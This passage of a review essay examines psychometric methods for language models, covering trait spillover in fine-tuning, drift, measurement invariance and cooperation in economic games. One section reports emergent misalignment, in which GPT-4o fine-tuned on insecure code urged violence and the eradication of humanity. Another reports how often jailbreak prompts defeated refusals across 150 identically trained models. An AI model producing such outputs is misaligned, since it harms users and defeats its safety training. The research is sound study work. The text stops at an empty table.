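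The researchers discarded 24 fine-tuning runs that had not changed the trait they targeted and added 21 that lowered seven of the traits. This left 89 versions of Qwen3.5-9B, 75 of its base model and 73 of Nemotron. Five traits, such as certainty and a taste for aesthetics, had no close match in personality psychology and were left out of the factor analysis, but the versions pushed toward them stayed in as rows. Parallel analysis on the remaining 19 traits supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, and the researchers kept three for all the models.

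| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, appetite for risk 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59 |
| 3 | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

The loadings are averages over the three models. For every factor, each model's loadings matched the average of the other two models' loadings with a congruence of at least 0.92. Together the factors explain about half the variance.

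In this analysis, cooperation groups with honesty and rule-following rather than with kindness. The side effects of training for cooperation are consistent with this grouping. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, raised punitiveness by 0.62, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. A forecast based on correlations among human traits had the opposite sign for all four. However, the third factor rests on only three traits, and cooperation was measured by a judge's ratings of written answers. No version played an economic game.

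Scores from games can serve as the columns of such a table. *CoopShift* (2026) measured cooperation in seven social dilemmas, including the public goods and trust games, on 21 released checkpoints from seven lineages. The checkpoints are versions saved at successive stages of a developer's training. The results would form a table of 21 rows and seven columns, but developers did not design the training stages to change particular traits, and checkpoints from the same lineage are closely related.

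### How the choice of targets affects the factors

The list of targets affects every correlation in this kind of table. Suppose that 24 runs each raise a different trait by 1 unit. Narcissism training also raises power-seeking by 0.25, power-seeking training raises narcissism by the same amount, and no other run affects either trait. Across the 24 rows, the two traits correlate at 0.44. If the researcher adds runs for five traits that resemble narcissism, such as boastfulness and entitlement, and each run raises both narcissism and power-seeking by 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.69. The original 24 runs still have exactly the same effects on the model. An earlier version of the study by Hunter and colleagues used a somewhat different set of traits and produced six factors instead of three.

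The correlation also doesn't show which trait influences the other. In the same example, if narcissism training raised power-seeking but power-seeking training had no effect on narcissism, the traits would still correlate at 0.20. Real spillover is often asymmetric. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. For fine-tuning in general, the effect of trait A on trait B was a poor predictor of the effect of B on A, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Effects were more symmetric under reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.56. One-way influence fits poorly with the factor model's assumption of a common cause.

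The match of 0.92 across the three models is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three learned from essentially the same material and the same judge scored them. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never isolate one trait, since an ordinary written answer carries cues about many. If the cooperative answers also sound scrupulous about rules, every model trained on them will learn both traits. The congruence would then show that the models react alike to the same texts, and the factor could be a property of the texts. Two of the three models also share their pretraining. The comparison figure of 0.58 for random data came from shuffling each trait's column, which tests whether the match could be due to chance but does not account for the shared material.

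In a side experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on ordinary answers from three other models, without aiming at any trait. The copies tended to move toward the traits of the model that wrote their training answers. Across traits, a copy's shift correlated with the difference between that author model and Llama at 0.90 for one author, 0.71 for another and 0.38 for the third, which was no better than chance. A stricter replication would therefore use a different author for each model's examples, or push one model toward half of the traits and another toward the other half, then compare the factors.

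The 89 versions of Qwen3.5-9B are also not fully independent rows, because up to four of them were pushed toward each trait, and versions that share a trait resemble one another to some degree. Parallel analysis compared them with random tables of 89 independent rows, where the largest eigenvalue expected from noise is about 2.1. With 24 independent rows it would be 3.6. When the researchers used only the versions fine-tuned to raise a trait, 14 to 18 per model, the analysis supported one or two factors. The third factor, which includes cooperation, thus depends on pooling prompted and trained versions, even though the methods have somewhat different side effects. The side effects of fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.58 with those of instructions and 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning.

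### Drift

Much of the effect of fine-tuning a model does not depend on which trait the training targets. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and measure it for each trait as the average spillover from all the fine-tuning runs aimed at other traits. They used drift to forecast the spillover from runs they had left out of the average. The forecasts did not use the run's target trait, but they had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual spillover. The best forecasts they found, which used the effects of the same fine-tuning on other models, reached 0.71.

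In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run made the model more likely to claim sentience (+0.72), more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.56) and less caring toward the user (−0.99). Fine-tuning on three neutral datasets shifted these traits in the same directions by smaller amounts. The drift was back toward the base model, correlating at 0.88 across the 24 traits with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Qwen3.5-9B. Almost any further training may therefore undo part of the training that made the model an assistant. Some of the lost concern for the user and added compliance seen after cooperation training could come from fine-tuning itself.

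Before the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues centered the rows by method. For each trait, they subtracted the average change over all versions made with the same method. They give no reason, but the obvious one is drift, because shifts that differ between methods affect correlations, although a shift shared by all the rows does not.

Suppose half the rows come from fine-tuned versions and half from prompted ones. Fine-tuning adds 2 units to both sentience claims and harmful compliance, while prompting changes neither. Within each half, the two traits are unrelated and have a variance of 1. When the halves are pooled, the traits correlate at 0.50, and the resulting factor only separates fine-tuned versions from prompted ones. Subtracting each method's average from its rows reduces the correlation to zero.

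Centering does not remove differences in how far individual runs drift. If every row comes from fine-tuning, and the drift averages 2 units with a standard deviation of 1, the two traits still correlate at 0.50 even after subtracting the average. Such differences are likely, since runs that moved their target further also had more spillover (rank correlation 0.45), and the reinforcement-learning runs differed in length because training stopped early once the reward was high enough. Part of any factor could therefore measure how strongly a run changed the model. A researcher could check this by removing from each row its component along the direction of the neutral runs and repeating the analysis.

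The same study looked for its behavioral factors in the internal activations of 24 fine-tuned versions of an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The average changes in activations pointed in broadly similar directions for any two versions, and the shared part made up about half of each change. With that part removed, traits that were opposites in behavior were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six factors from the earlier version of the study, only empathy reappeared more clearly than chance would produce.

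### Narrow training that moves many behaviors

The best-known case of one training change affecting many behaviors is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money or calling for the eradication of humanity. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the intent the code implied must have made the difference.

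These behaviors may share a cause inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data uses the same small set of internal directions, which the model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent. Factor analysis can only infer a common cause from correlations, but in this experiment, changing a candidate cause directly also changed the behaviors. The result also fits the persona selection model.

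However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and suggested that some of it may reflect artifacts of the datasets and tests.

Domingues and colleagues used such training to make a second population. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each, including insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong legal advice. For the 104 resulting versions, they measured how much eight kinds of misbehavior had increased outside the subject of the training. Most datasets had a control with the same prompts and good answers. Training on the controls hardly changed the models. The average shift was −0.02 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, compared with 0.23 for the harmful versions.

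One component explained 77.5 percent of the variance, and all eight misbehaviors loaded positively on it. The second explained 9.8 percent and was mostly deception. Domingues and colleagues centered their rows by dataset, subtracting from each version the average over the eight models trained on the same data. This removes differences between kinds of training and leaves mainly differences in how strongly each model reacts to training of any kind. The first component therefore does not establish that training which makes a model worse in one way makes it worse in every way.

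The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B. Across the eight models' averages, hallucination and abusive content correlate at 0.97. The large component is thus close to a ranking of eight models by susceptibility, and each model is measured 13 times in the 104 rows. Part of the ranking may have technical causes. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method barely affected Qwen3.8-27B, because it left the main pathway untouched in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its "misalignment" could be lost competence.

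To learn whether, within one model, some datasets shift all eight behaviors more than other datasets do, a researcher would instead subtract each model's average. Some results suggest that the behaviors would separate more in that analysis. Training on flawed mathematics mainly raised deception, and deception shifted more than any other behavior for nine of the 13 datasets.

### Siblings from the same recipe

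Training models with the same recipe but different random seeds avoids the problem of chosen targets, because nobody selects how the models differ. The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A factor among these models would show which behaviors vary together because of those random choices.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built the most complete family of this kind. They started with 75 small models of one billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes, and gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. Each of the resulting 150 models answered the same 3,212 prompts, designed to get around a model's refusals, 20 times, and the researchers compared how often each prompt succeeded.

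| What two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

The correlations allow for sampling noise. Chang and colleagues call the first kind of pair identical twins. Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data were hardly more alike than models trained on different data. Even a rerun with the original seed did not recreate the original, because tiny differences in how the chips calculate also affect training. Models from such reruns correlated at 0.844, much closer to the siblings than to the twins. The individual in this population is therefore one particular run, and its seed does not identify it.

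The pattern of refusals and the overall rate had different origins. The data recipe explained 49 percent of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32 percent, and the safety-training seed 19 percent. If cooperation works the same way, a model's average cooperation rate could depend heavily on its training data, while the situations in which it cooperates could depend on chance differences between pretraining runs. The percentages have wide intervals (12 to 70 for the recipe), and the models are far smaller than any current assistant.

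Other studies retrain only the last stage, which costs much less:

- Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models with three seeds each and scored them on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed. Seeds made a small difference. When the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, each model's pattern of biases still followed its pretraining more than the data.
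- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions for each pair of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.
- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures on three models with three seeds. The typical spread between seeds in a score for political agreement ranged from 0.012 to 0.076.

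These results are also relevant to Hunter and colleagues' study, which used a single run, with one seed, for each target. A seed that happens to make training more effective could raise several traits at once, and with only one run per target, that effect can't be distinguished from the effect of the target.

No factor analysis of a seed-retrained population seems to have been published yet. One obstacle is that the models differ so little. If siblings' cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 0.04, which is within the range above, measuring a rate near 50 percent with a reliability of 0.90 would take about 1,400 plays of each game per model. For distinct models, with the standard deviation of 0.22 used earlier, it would take about 47. The plays take little computing, but pretraining each model takes a lot. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs of a seven-billion-parameter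 model, each of which took about 15,000 hours on one high-end chip. Repeating only the final training is feasible, but the resulting models would differ even less.

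## Testing whether a factor means the same across models and against humans

Whatever the rows of the data represent, researchers usually want to compare groups of them, such as one company's models with another's, or models with people. The comparison assumes that a given score reflects the same level of the trait in every group. This assumption can fail even when separate analyses of each group produce factors that deserve the same name.

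### The definition and its steps

Psychometricians call the condition measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, gave a definition that he credited to Mellenbergh. In the symbols used here, it is

F(x | f, g) = F(x | f)

where x is a unit's scores, f its level on the trait, g its group, and F the probability distribution of the scores. Once a researcher knows how cooperative a model is, learning which company made it should not change the prediction of how it plays. The groups may still differ in the trait itself.

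For the factor model, each group has its own equation:

x = τ_g + Λ_g f + ε_g

The intercepts in τ_g are the scores expected from a unit whose trait level is zero. The earlier form of the equation left them out because rescaling gave every column a mean of 0. Researchers usually test invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

- Same pattern (configural invariance): the same games load on the same factors in every group, though the loadings may differ in size.
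- Same loadings (metric invariance): one more unit of the trait adds the same amount to a game's score in every group. Researchers can then compare how strongly the trait relates to something else, such as model size.
- Same intercepts (scalar invariance): units with equal trait levels have equal expected scores in every game, so researchers can compare the groups' averages.

Meredith argued that fairness in hiring or admissions also requires ε to have the same variance in each group. Otherwise, two equally qualified applicants from different groups could have different chances of passing. For answers on a scale such as 1 to 5, Lin replaces equal intercepts with equal thresholds, the trait levels at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next.

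The usual test is a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher fits a model to all the groups together, first with separate parameters and then with the loadings and intercepts forced to be equal. If a restriction makes the fit much worse, that kind of invariance does not hold. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a common rule for samples above 300 treats a drop of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index (CFI) as a warning sign if a second measure of fit also worsens. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* notes that there is no consensus on these cutoffs.

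*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applied the procedure to men and women simulated by a language model. Forcing equal loadings lowered the CFI only from 0.954 to 0.953, but forcing equal intercepts as well lowered it to 0.932. Simulated men and women with the same trait level would therefore be expected to answer at least some questions differently.

### Two families with the same trait

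In this invented example, two families of models have identical loadings, measured in percentage points per standard deviation of cooperativeness. Family B's developer has trained its models to split any sum evenly, which raises their giving in the dictator game by 15 percentage points at every level of cooperativeness.

| Game | Intercept, family A | Intercept, family B | Loading, both families |
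|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: % cooperating | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Public goods: % contributed | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Dictator: % given away | 25 | 40 | 8 |
| Average of the three | 41.7 | 46.7 | 11 |

Two models with a trait level of zero, one from each family, are equally cooperative, but the family B model scores 5 points higher on average. One standard deviation of the trait corresponds to 11 points, so the scores overstate family B's cooperativeness relative to family A's by 0.45 standard deviations. A family A model with a trait level of 0.3 would score 45.0 and rank below the family B model despite being more cooperative.

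A researcher can detect this only because the advantage is uneven across games. If family B's intercepts were instead higher by 7.5, 5 and 4 points in the three games, the scores would look the same as if its models had half a standard deviation more of the trait. To run the test, the researcher must assume that some games, called anchors, work the same way in both families.

Uneven intercepts can also create factors. Meredith analyzed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When he combined the groups and ignored sex, three factors fit the scores poorly. A fourth improved the fit, but it made sense only as a difference between the sexes. The component in Epoch AI's ability tests that separated Claude models from OpenAI's could have arisen the same way. Meredith also warned that invariance between the sexes would not guarantee invariance between age groups within each sex. Similarly,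 a factor may be invariant between two developers' models but not between generations of those models.

### Too few models in each family

A one-factor model of ten games has ten intercepts, ten loadings and ten residual variances per family. These 30 numbers can be estimated from a dozen AI models, but the estimates would be nearly useless. If two games correlate at 0.60 among 12 models of one family, then by Fisher's transformation their correlation among 12 models of a second family would have to be about −0.23 or lower for the difference to be significant. The test would usually pass whether or not the games worked alike in both families, so a pass would be little evidence that they did.

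Real model families are even smaller. Contreras had at most four models from any one developer. A researcher could take several hundred descendants of Llama and several hundred of Qwen from an open leaderboard, but that would compare how two base models respond to further training.

The alternatives either change the unit or ask a narrower question.

| Approach | Row | Groups compared | What it assumes about the unit |
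|---|---|---|---|
| Personas within each model | Persona | Models | Characters inside a model differ from one another as models do |
| Fine-tuned versions within each model | Fine-tuned version | Models | Versions made by training differ from one another as separately developed models do |
| Leave one family out | Distinct model | All models, and all but one family | The remaining families form one population |
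| Tests of single games | Distinct model | Families | The other games measure each model's trait equally well in every family |

Personas solve the sample-size problem. With 500 personas in each of two models, a fall in a correlation from 0.60 to about 0.51 would be statistically significant. If both models play the same 500 characters, the analysis has to account for the paired rows. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compares models in this way, using personas built from real people's survey answers. On one of its two personality questionnaires, the models' patterns became more alike when the persona descriptions contained more information. Such a match shows that the characters vary along similar dimensions in both models, but the models' default assistants could still differ from each other on other dimensions.

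The three populations in Hunter and colleagues' study of fine-tuned versions also had closely matching loadings. But congruence ignores the overall size of the loadings, so even perfect congruence would not establish metric invariance. Centering the rows removed the information about intercepts, too.

Refitting the factor analysis with one model family left out keeps the distinct model as the unit of analysis. In Contreras's refits, between 90 and 100 percent of the questionnaire items stayed on their original factor. When a factor's items no longer load together, as happened with verbosity when OpenAI's models were left out, the cause is ambiguous. The omitted family may have had different intercepts that kept those items correlated, or it may have contained the models that differed most on a genuine trait.

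The last approach examines one game at a time for differential functioning, meaning that models from different families play that game differently despite having the same trait level. In the invented example, a researcher would predict each model's dictator giving from its family and its average in the other games. The family effect estimates the difference in intercepts, and an interaction between family and average would indicate different loadings. If dictator giving has a standard deviation of 10 points among models with the same average, then with 12 independent models per family, the standard error of the family effect is about 4 points. The 15-point advantage would be obvious, but a 5-point one would not.

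Noise in the other games can produce false alarms. If family B is one standard deviation more cooperative and the average of the other games has a reliability of 0.7, models matched on that average still differ by 0.3 standard deviations in the trait. The dictator game would then appear to favor family B by 2.4 points even if it were fair.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether the difficulty of individual items shifted between languages, with about 100 open models as the respondents. The items were mathematics and general-knowledge questions translated into as many as 11 languages, which served as the groups. For each language, they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least as anchors to put that language on the same scale as English, then tested how far each remaining item had shifted. They traced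 the instability in difficulty to particular items rather than a shift in the whole test.

They also estimated each item's difficulty, which roughly corresponds to an intercept, and its discrimination, which corresponds to a loading. Between languages, difficulty rankings correlated at about 0.5 on average, and discrimination rankings at only about 0.1. Estimates from two halves of the models agreed strongly within a language, so noise does not explain the gap. Loadings transferred less well than intercepts in this study, although results from ability tests may not apply well to games. Under the same rule, a study of ten games would have only two or three anchors, and one badly chosen anchor would distort every comparison.

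### How a game can measure something else

Several common failures have the same form. In a share q of plays, something other than the trait decides the model's choice, and the score in those plays averages m. If this happens equally often at every trait level, the expected score is

(1 − q)(τ + λf) + qm

so the loading shrinks from λ to (1 − q)λ and the intercept moves toward m. The table applies this to an invented prisoner's dilemma in which a model with a trait level of zero would cooperate 70 percent of the time. The first three failures affect 40 percent of plays.

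| What goes wrong | Average score in the affected plays | Intercept | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None affected | 70 | 15 |
| The model misreads the payoffs and in effect chooses at random | 50 | 62 | 9 |
| The model recognizes the game and gives the textbook answer, to defect | 0 | 42 | 9 |
| The model refuses, and the researcher records the midpoint | 50 | 62 | 9 |
| The model favors the letter that marks cooperation, adding 10 points to every play | None singled out | 80 | 15 |

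Misreading lowers the loading more if the model confuses the two options, because a cooperative model then defects by mistake and a selfish one cooperates. If this happens in 40 percent of plays, the loading falls from 15 to 3. Asking the model in a separate conversation what each player earns in each outcome would measure how often it misreads the table. This check matters most when a study compares small models with large ones, because misreading could weaken the small models' loadings and make their character look less coherent.

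Recognition is harder to rule out because the games are famous. The clearest evidence comes from a different classic experiment, in which people's estimates drift toward an arbitrary number they have just seen. Zhang and Ma's version asked for the number of African countries. The models hardly reacted to the arbitrary number because they usually knew the answer, so the question tested their recall rather than the judgment under uncertainty it tests in people. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure of 54 in 99.95 percent of cases, and two newer models did so in at least 92.95 percent. Similarly, a model that recognizes the prisoner's dilemma may be repeating what economists have written about it. Unfamiliar payoffs reduce this risk, as do disguises such as Cook and colleagues' currency trader, though a disguise also changes the situation.

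Models differ greatly in how often they give usable answers to questionnaires. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, put 777 questions from 21 psychological questionnaires to six models. With no added prompt, an average of 70 percent of answers were usable, ranging from 50 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rest were refusals or too neutral to score. A prompt asking the model to answer as someone taking a psychological test raised the average to 90 percent, but it also changed scores on the questionnaires' subscales. Increases averaged 3.3 percent of the maximum score, and decreases averaged 2.1 percent.

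Researchers also have to decide how to record a refusal. Sühr and colleagues recorded it as the middle of the scale, which has the effect shown in the table. Leaving refusals out avoids that problem only if the model would have made similar choices in the plays it refused and the plays it completed. It may be better to give refusals a separate column. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tests separately whether the language of a question changes the answer and whether it changes the chance of getting one. The paper does not call the results differential functioning in the usual sense, because its comparisons do not adjust for an underlying trait.

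Option order and labels shift the intercept without weakening the loading. Two model families with different letter preferences will therefore appear to differ in cooperativeness unless the researcher swaps the order and labels in half of the plays.

### Comparing models with people

Similar averages are weak evidence that a test measures the same trait in models and people. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reversed statements for each trait, a program that always answers 4 out of 5 scores 3 on every trait, because each reversed answer counts as 2. In one human sample the averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program would seem to have an ordinary personality. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this weakness to argue for testing invariance before comparing scores. The economic games have the same problem, since a model that chose at random would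 cooperate in half of its prisoner's dilemmas, a rate that could easily be mistaken for a person's.

The earlier 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues found differences in both intercepts and loadings. To measure agreement bias, they reverse-scored the reversed statements and subtracted their average from that of the forward statements. The result should be near 0 for an unbiased respondent and would be 4 for one who always strongly agreed. It was close to 0 for people on average, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A bias of 1.5 means that the model's answers are about 0.75 points too high on the agreement scale, whatever the statement. GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89 percent of the people, but this was not statistically significant.

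For the loadings, the five-factor structure was fitted to the answers of 100 personas per model. The table gives the comparative fit index (CFI) when all the questions were asked in one conversation and when each was asked in a separate conversation.

| Respondents | One conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 personas | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 personas | 0.32 | 0.29 |

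The comparison figure for people was 0.71, from a different Big Five questionnaire. With an added factor for the tendency to agree, the model fit human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the estimation never converged for any language model. Sühr and colleagues therefore did not run a multi-group test, because it makes no sense to force parameters to be equal when the structure fits neither group. Internal consistency did not reveal the poor fit. In single conversations, Llama 2's Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.94, but a single-factor model of each trait had an average CFI of 0.49.

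*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects this use of factor models. It argues that samples of real people often fail tests of fit and invariance, so nobody should expect simulated people to pass them, and a failure is little evidence of how realistic the simulation is. The human CFI of 0.71 supports the claim about real people. But comparing groups' scores requires invariance, however realistic the simulation is. If two human samples fail the invariance test, a comparison of their averages is doubtful too.

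Sühr and colleagues (2026) use the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" as an example. Among 470 people, it loaded at 0.60 on open-mindedness and at no more than 0.22 on the other four traits. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the statement loaded at 0.25 on open-mindedness, 0.24 on neuroticism and −0.21 on conscientiousness. Open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the statement and about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

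The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human loading describes differences among people, while the GPT-4 loading describes differences among repeated runs of one model. Eighteen of the 60 statements got the same answer every time, so they had to be left out of the analysis. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but note that treating models as individuals would require defining a representative sample of language models.

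Sühr and colleagues also doubt that invariance holds among language models themselves. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its score without making it more intelligent in general, so two models with different training can have the same score for different reasons. Similarly, training on fair division could raise a model's cooperation score without making it more cooperative in general. They conclude that researchers should stop giving models human tests and build new ones for AI. New items alone are not enough, though, since scores on Contreras's questionnaire, which was written for chatbots, barely tracked behavior.

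Differences across languages are another sign that a factor may not mean the same thing everywhere. Xie and colleagues translated their questionnaires into seven languages besides English. On 43 of 112 subscales, the average score in at least one of these languages differed from the English score by 5 to 20.2 percent of the maximum. The largest change was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing self-worth on God's love. In Russian, the models scored 8.2 percent higher on extraversion.

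Xie and colleagues compared scores but did not test loadings or intercepts, so a difference in scores could mean that the translated questions work differently or that the model adopts a different character in Arabic. The smaller differences also deserve caution because the study makes 784 comparisons (112 subscales in seven languages), and the added prompt alone moved 26 subscales by 4 percent or more.

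Most of this evidence concerns old models. Both studies by Sühr and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the studies by Xie and colleagues used models ranging from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1, which dates from early 2025. Zhang and Ma tested four newer models, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus, on Big Five questionnaires. Each of their personas, which they call "digital twins", was based on one real participant. They used a network method instead of ordinary factor analysis. It sorts items into clusters by how they correlate and gives each item a loading on its cluster.

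The pattern has become more human-like in some models. On the first questionnaire, Gemma's twins reproduced the five expected clusters regardless of how much information the prompt contained, while Qwen's did so with only one prompt. But no comparison between people and their twins reached metric invariance. Loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items and were often stronger for the twins, which fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that personas exaggerate human correlations. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half of the loadings differed, but the human answers did not form five clean clusters either.

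Zhang and Ma then tried to correct the twins with a small sample of real answers. Adjusting each item's average almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores but hardly improved how well the twins' answers tracked those of individual people. This kind of correction changes the intercepts but not the loadings.

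## Whether the human cooperative phenotype appears in language models

If language models have a cooperative phenotype, those that cooperate more in one game should also cooperate more in others. Evidence for this has to meet the standard set by studies of people. Most of the evidence from models comes from studies with other aims, so testing for the trait requires reanalyzing their published figures.

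### The trait in people

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand introduced the term "cooperative phenotype" in 2014 for a willingness to make sacrifices for others that stays with a person across situations and over time. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* tested the idea on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that cooperation was stable across both situations and time. A phenotype is an observable characteristic, and economic games cannot determine whether genes or upbringing produced it.

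A person who plays several games in one sitting may repeat an earlier choice. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, reduced this risk by leaving several months between any two games. The same people played two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game in both roles, a dictator game and a faith game, in which a player chooses between a sure sum and whatever a dictator has decided to give. Their behavior was strongly consistent across all five games.

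In *Personality predicts social preferences* (Brocklebank, 2011), 67 people played 12 games for real money and played them again two weeks later, and their choices correlated at 0.84 between sessions. The 12 choices, together with six measures of what the players expected others to do, reflected a single dimension of concern for other players' payoffs.

The human cooperative phenotype does not include the tendency to punish uncooperative players, a distinction that is useful for testing models. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, people made decisions in ten situations. Generosity, trust and trustworthiness correlated positively, but the tendency to punish was not part of the pattern. Several other studies have found the same separation.

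Other results count against a single trait, or at least a strong one. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a public goods game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. A theory that people dislike unequal outcomes predicted the group's behavior fairly well but individuals' behavior less well. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, compared two kinds of social dilemma with matched incentives. People's average cooperation carried over from one to the other, but 28 percent of responses were clear preference reversals. Mullett and colleagues still concluded that prosociality is best described as an individual trait, similar to risk aversion.

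Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016) found separate factors for altruistic, norm-driven, strategic and self-reported behavior instead of a single factor. The distinction between altruistic and strategic cooperation matters a great deal for language models.

Economists also disagree about whether the games predict behavior outside the laboratory. Some studies found that people who give more in games help more in real situations, while at least one systematic comparison found that games explained field behavior poorly. The same question would apply to a cooperation factor in models, since a model that shares points in a game may not share information or computing time when it works as an agent.

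### What would count as a replication

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) concerns how closely the play of calibrated models matches that of groups of people. But a set of models could match the average person in every game and still lack the human cooperative phenotype, if the models that gave more in a dictator game were no more likely than the others to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

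A replication would need several games in which helping another player is costly, and others in which players can pay to punish. The games should be one-shot, because in a repeated game even a selfish player may cooperate in the hope of being repaid, which can be mistaken for generosity. The researcher should also measure everything twice, which for people means waiting some weeks or months. Waiting does not change a model's weights, so the equivalent of a retest depends on the unit of analysis.

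| Unit in each row | Counterpart of testing the same person months later | What a human-like factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct model | Same weights, with the games reworded | Some models are more cooperative than others in general |
| Persona | Same description, in new conversations with the games reworded | The model plays some characters as cooperative throughout |
| Prompt variant | A paraphrase that keeps the same framing | Some framings raise every kind of helping but not punishment |
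| Run | A second set of games later in the same conversation | Conversations settle into cooperative or selfish patterns |
| Fine-tuned version | Same training data with a new random seed | Training changes helping as a whole |

The table's first row is closest to the claim about humans, but it has the fewest available units. With 25 models, the intervals around correlations are wide.

A model's cooperation also depends on its partner. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models' cooperation with copies of themselves depended on whether they inferred that the other player would choose as they did, although it appeared to come from self-recognition. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own. A study in which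 every model plays against its own copy would therefore partly measure what each model expects the copy to do.

No study of language models seems to meet all these conditions. The largest study comes closest in the number of models and games, and a much smaller study uses the right kind of games.

### Twenty-five models in repeated games

Affonso's study tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, trust and coordination. The cooperation score is an average over ten of the games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and the El Farol bar, where going out pays off only if fewer than 60 percent of the players go. It isn't obvious which choice in the bar game is the cooperative one.

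The models' scores range from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The human averages that Affonso cites fall near the middle, at about 37 percent cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and 38 percent of the endowment contributed in public goods games. The models differ enough on these scores for a factor analysis, but they hardly differ on other measures, such as coordination rates, which all lie between 0.62 and 0.85.

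The 25 models fell into two groups that faced different sets of partners. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. They played five trials for each combination of game and partner. The other nine, all frontier models, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The split happens to divide Anthropic's models by price, with the two Haiku models in the first group and the Sonnet and Opus models in the second.

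The supplement has the data to estimate the effect of this difference. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, with the number of rounds in each case. Averaging the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often the model would cooperate with a partner that cooperates half the time.

| Model | Cooperation rate, % | Rounds that followed cooperation by the partner, % | Estimated rate if the partner cooperated half the time, % |
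|---|---|---|---|
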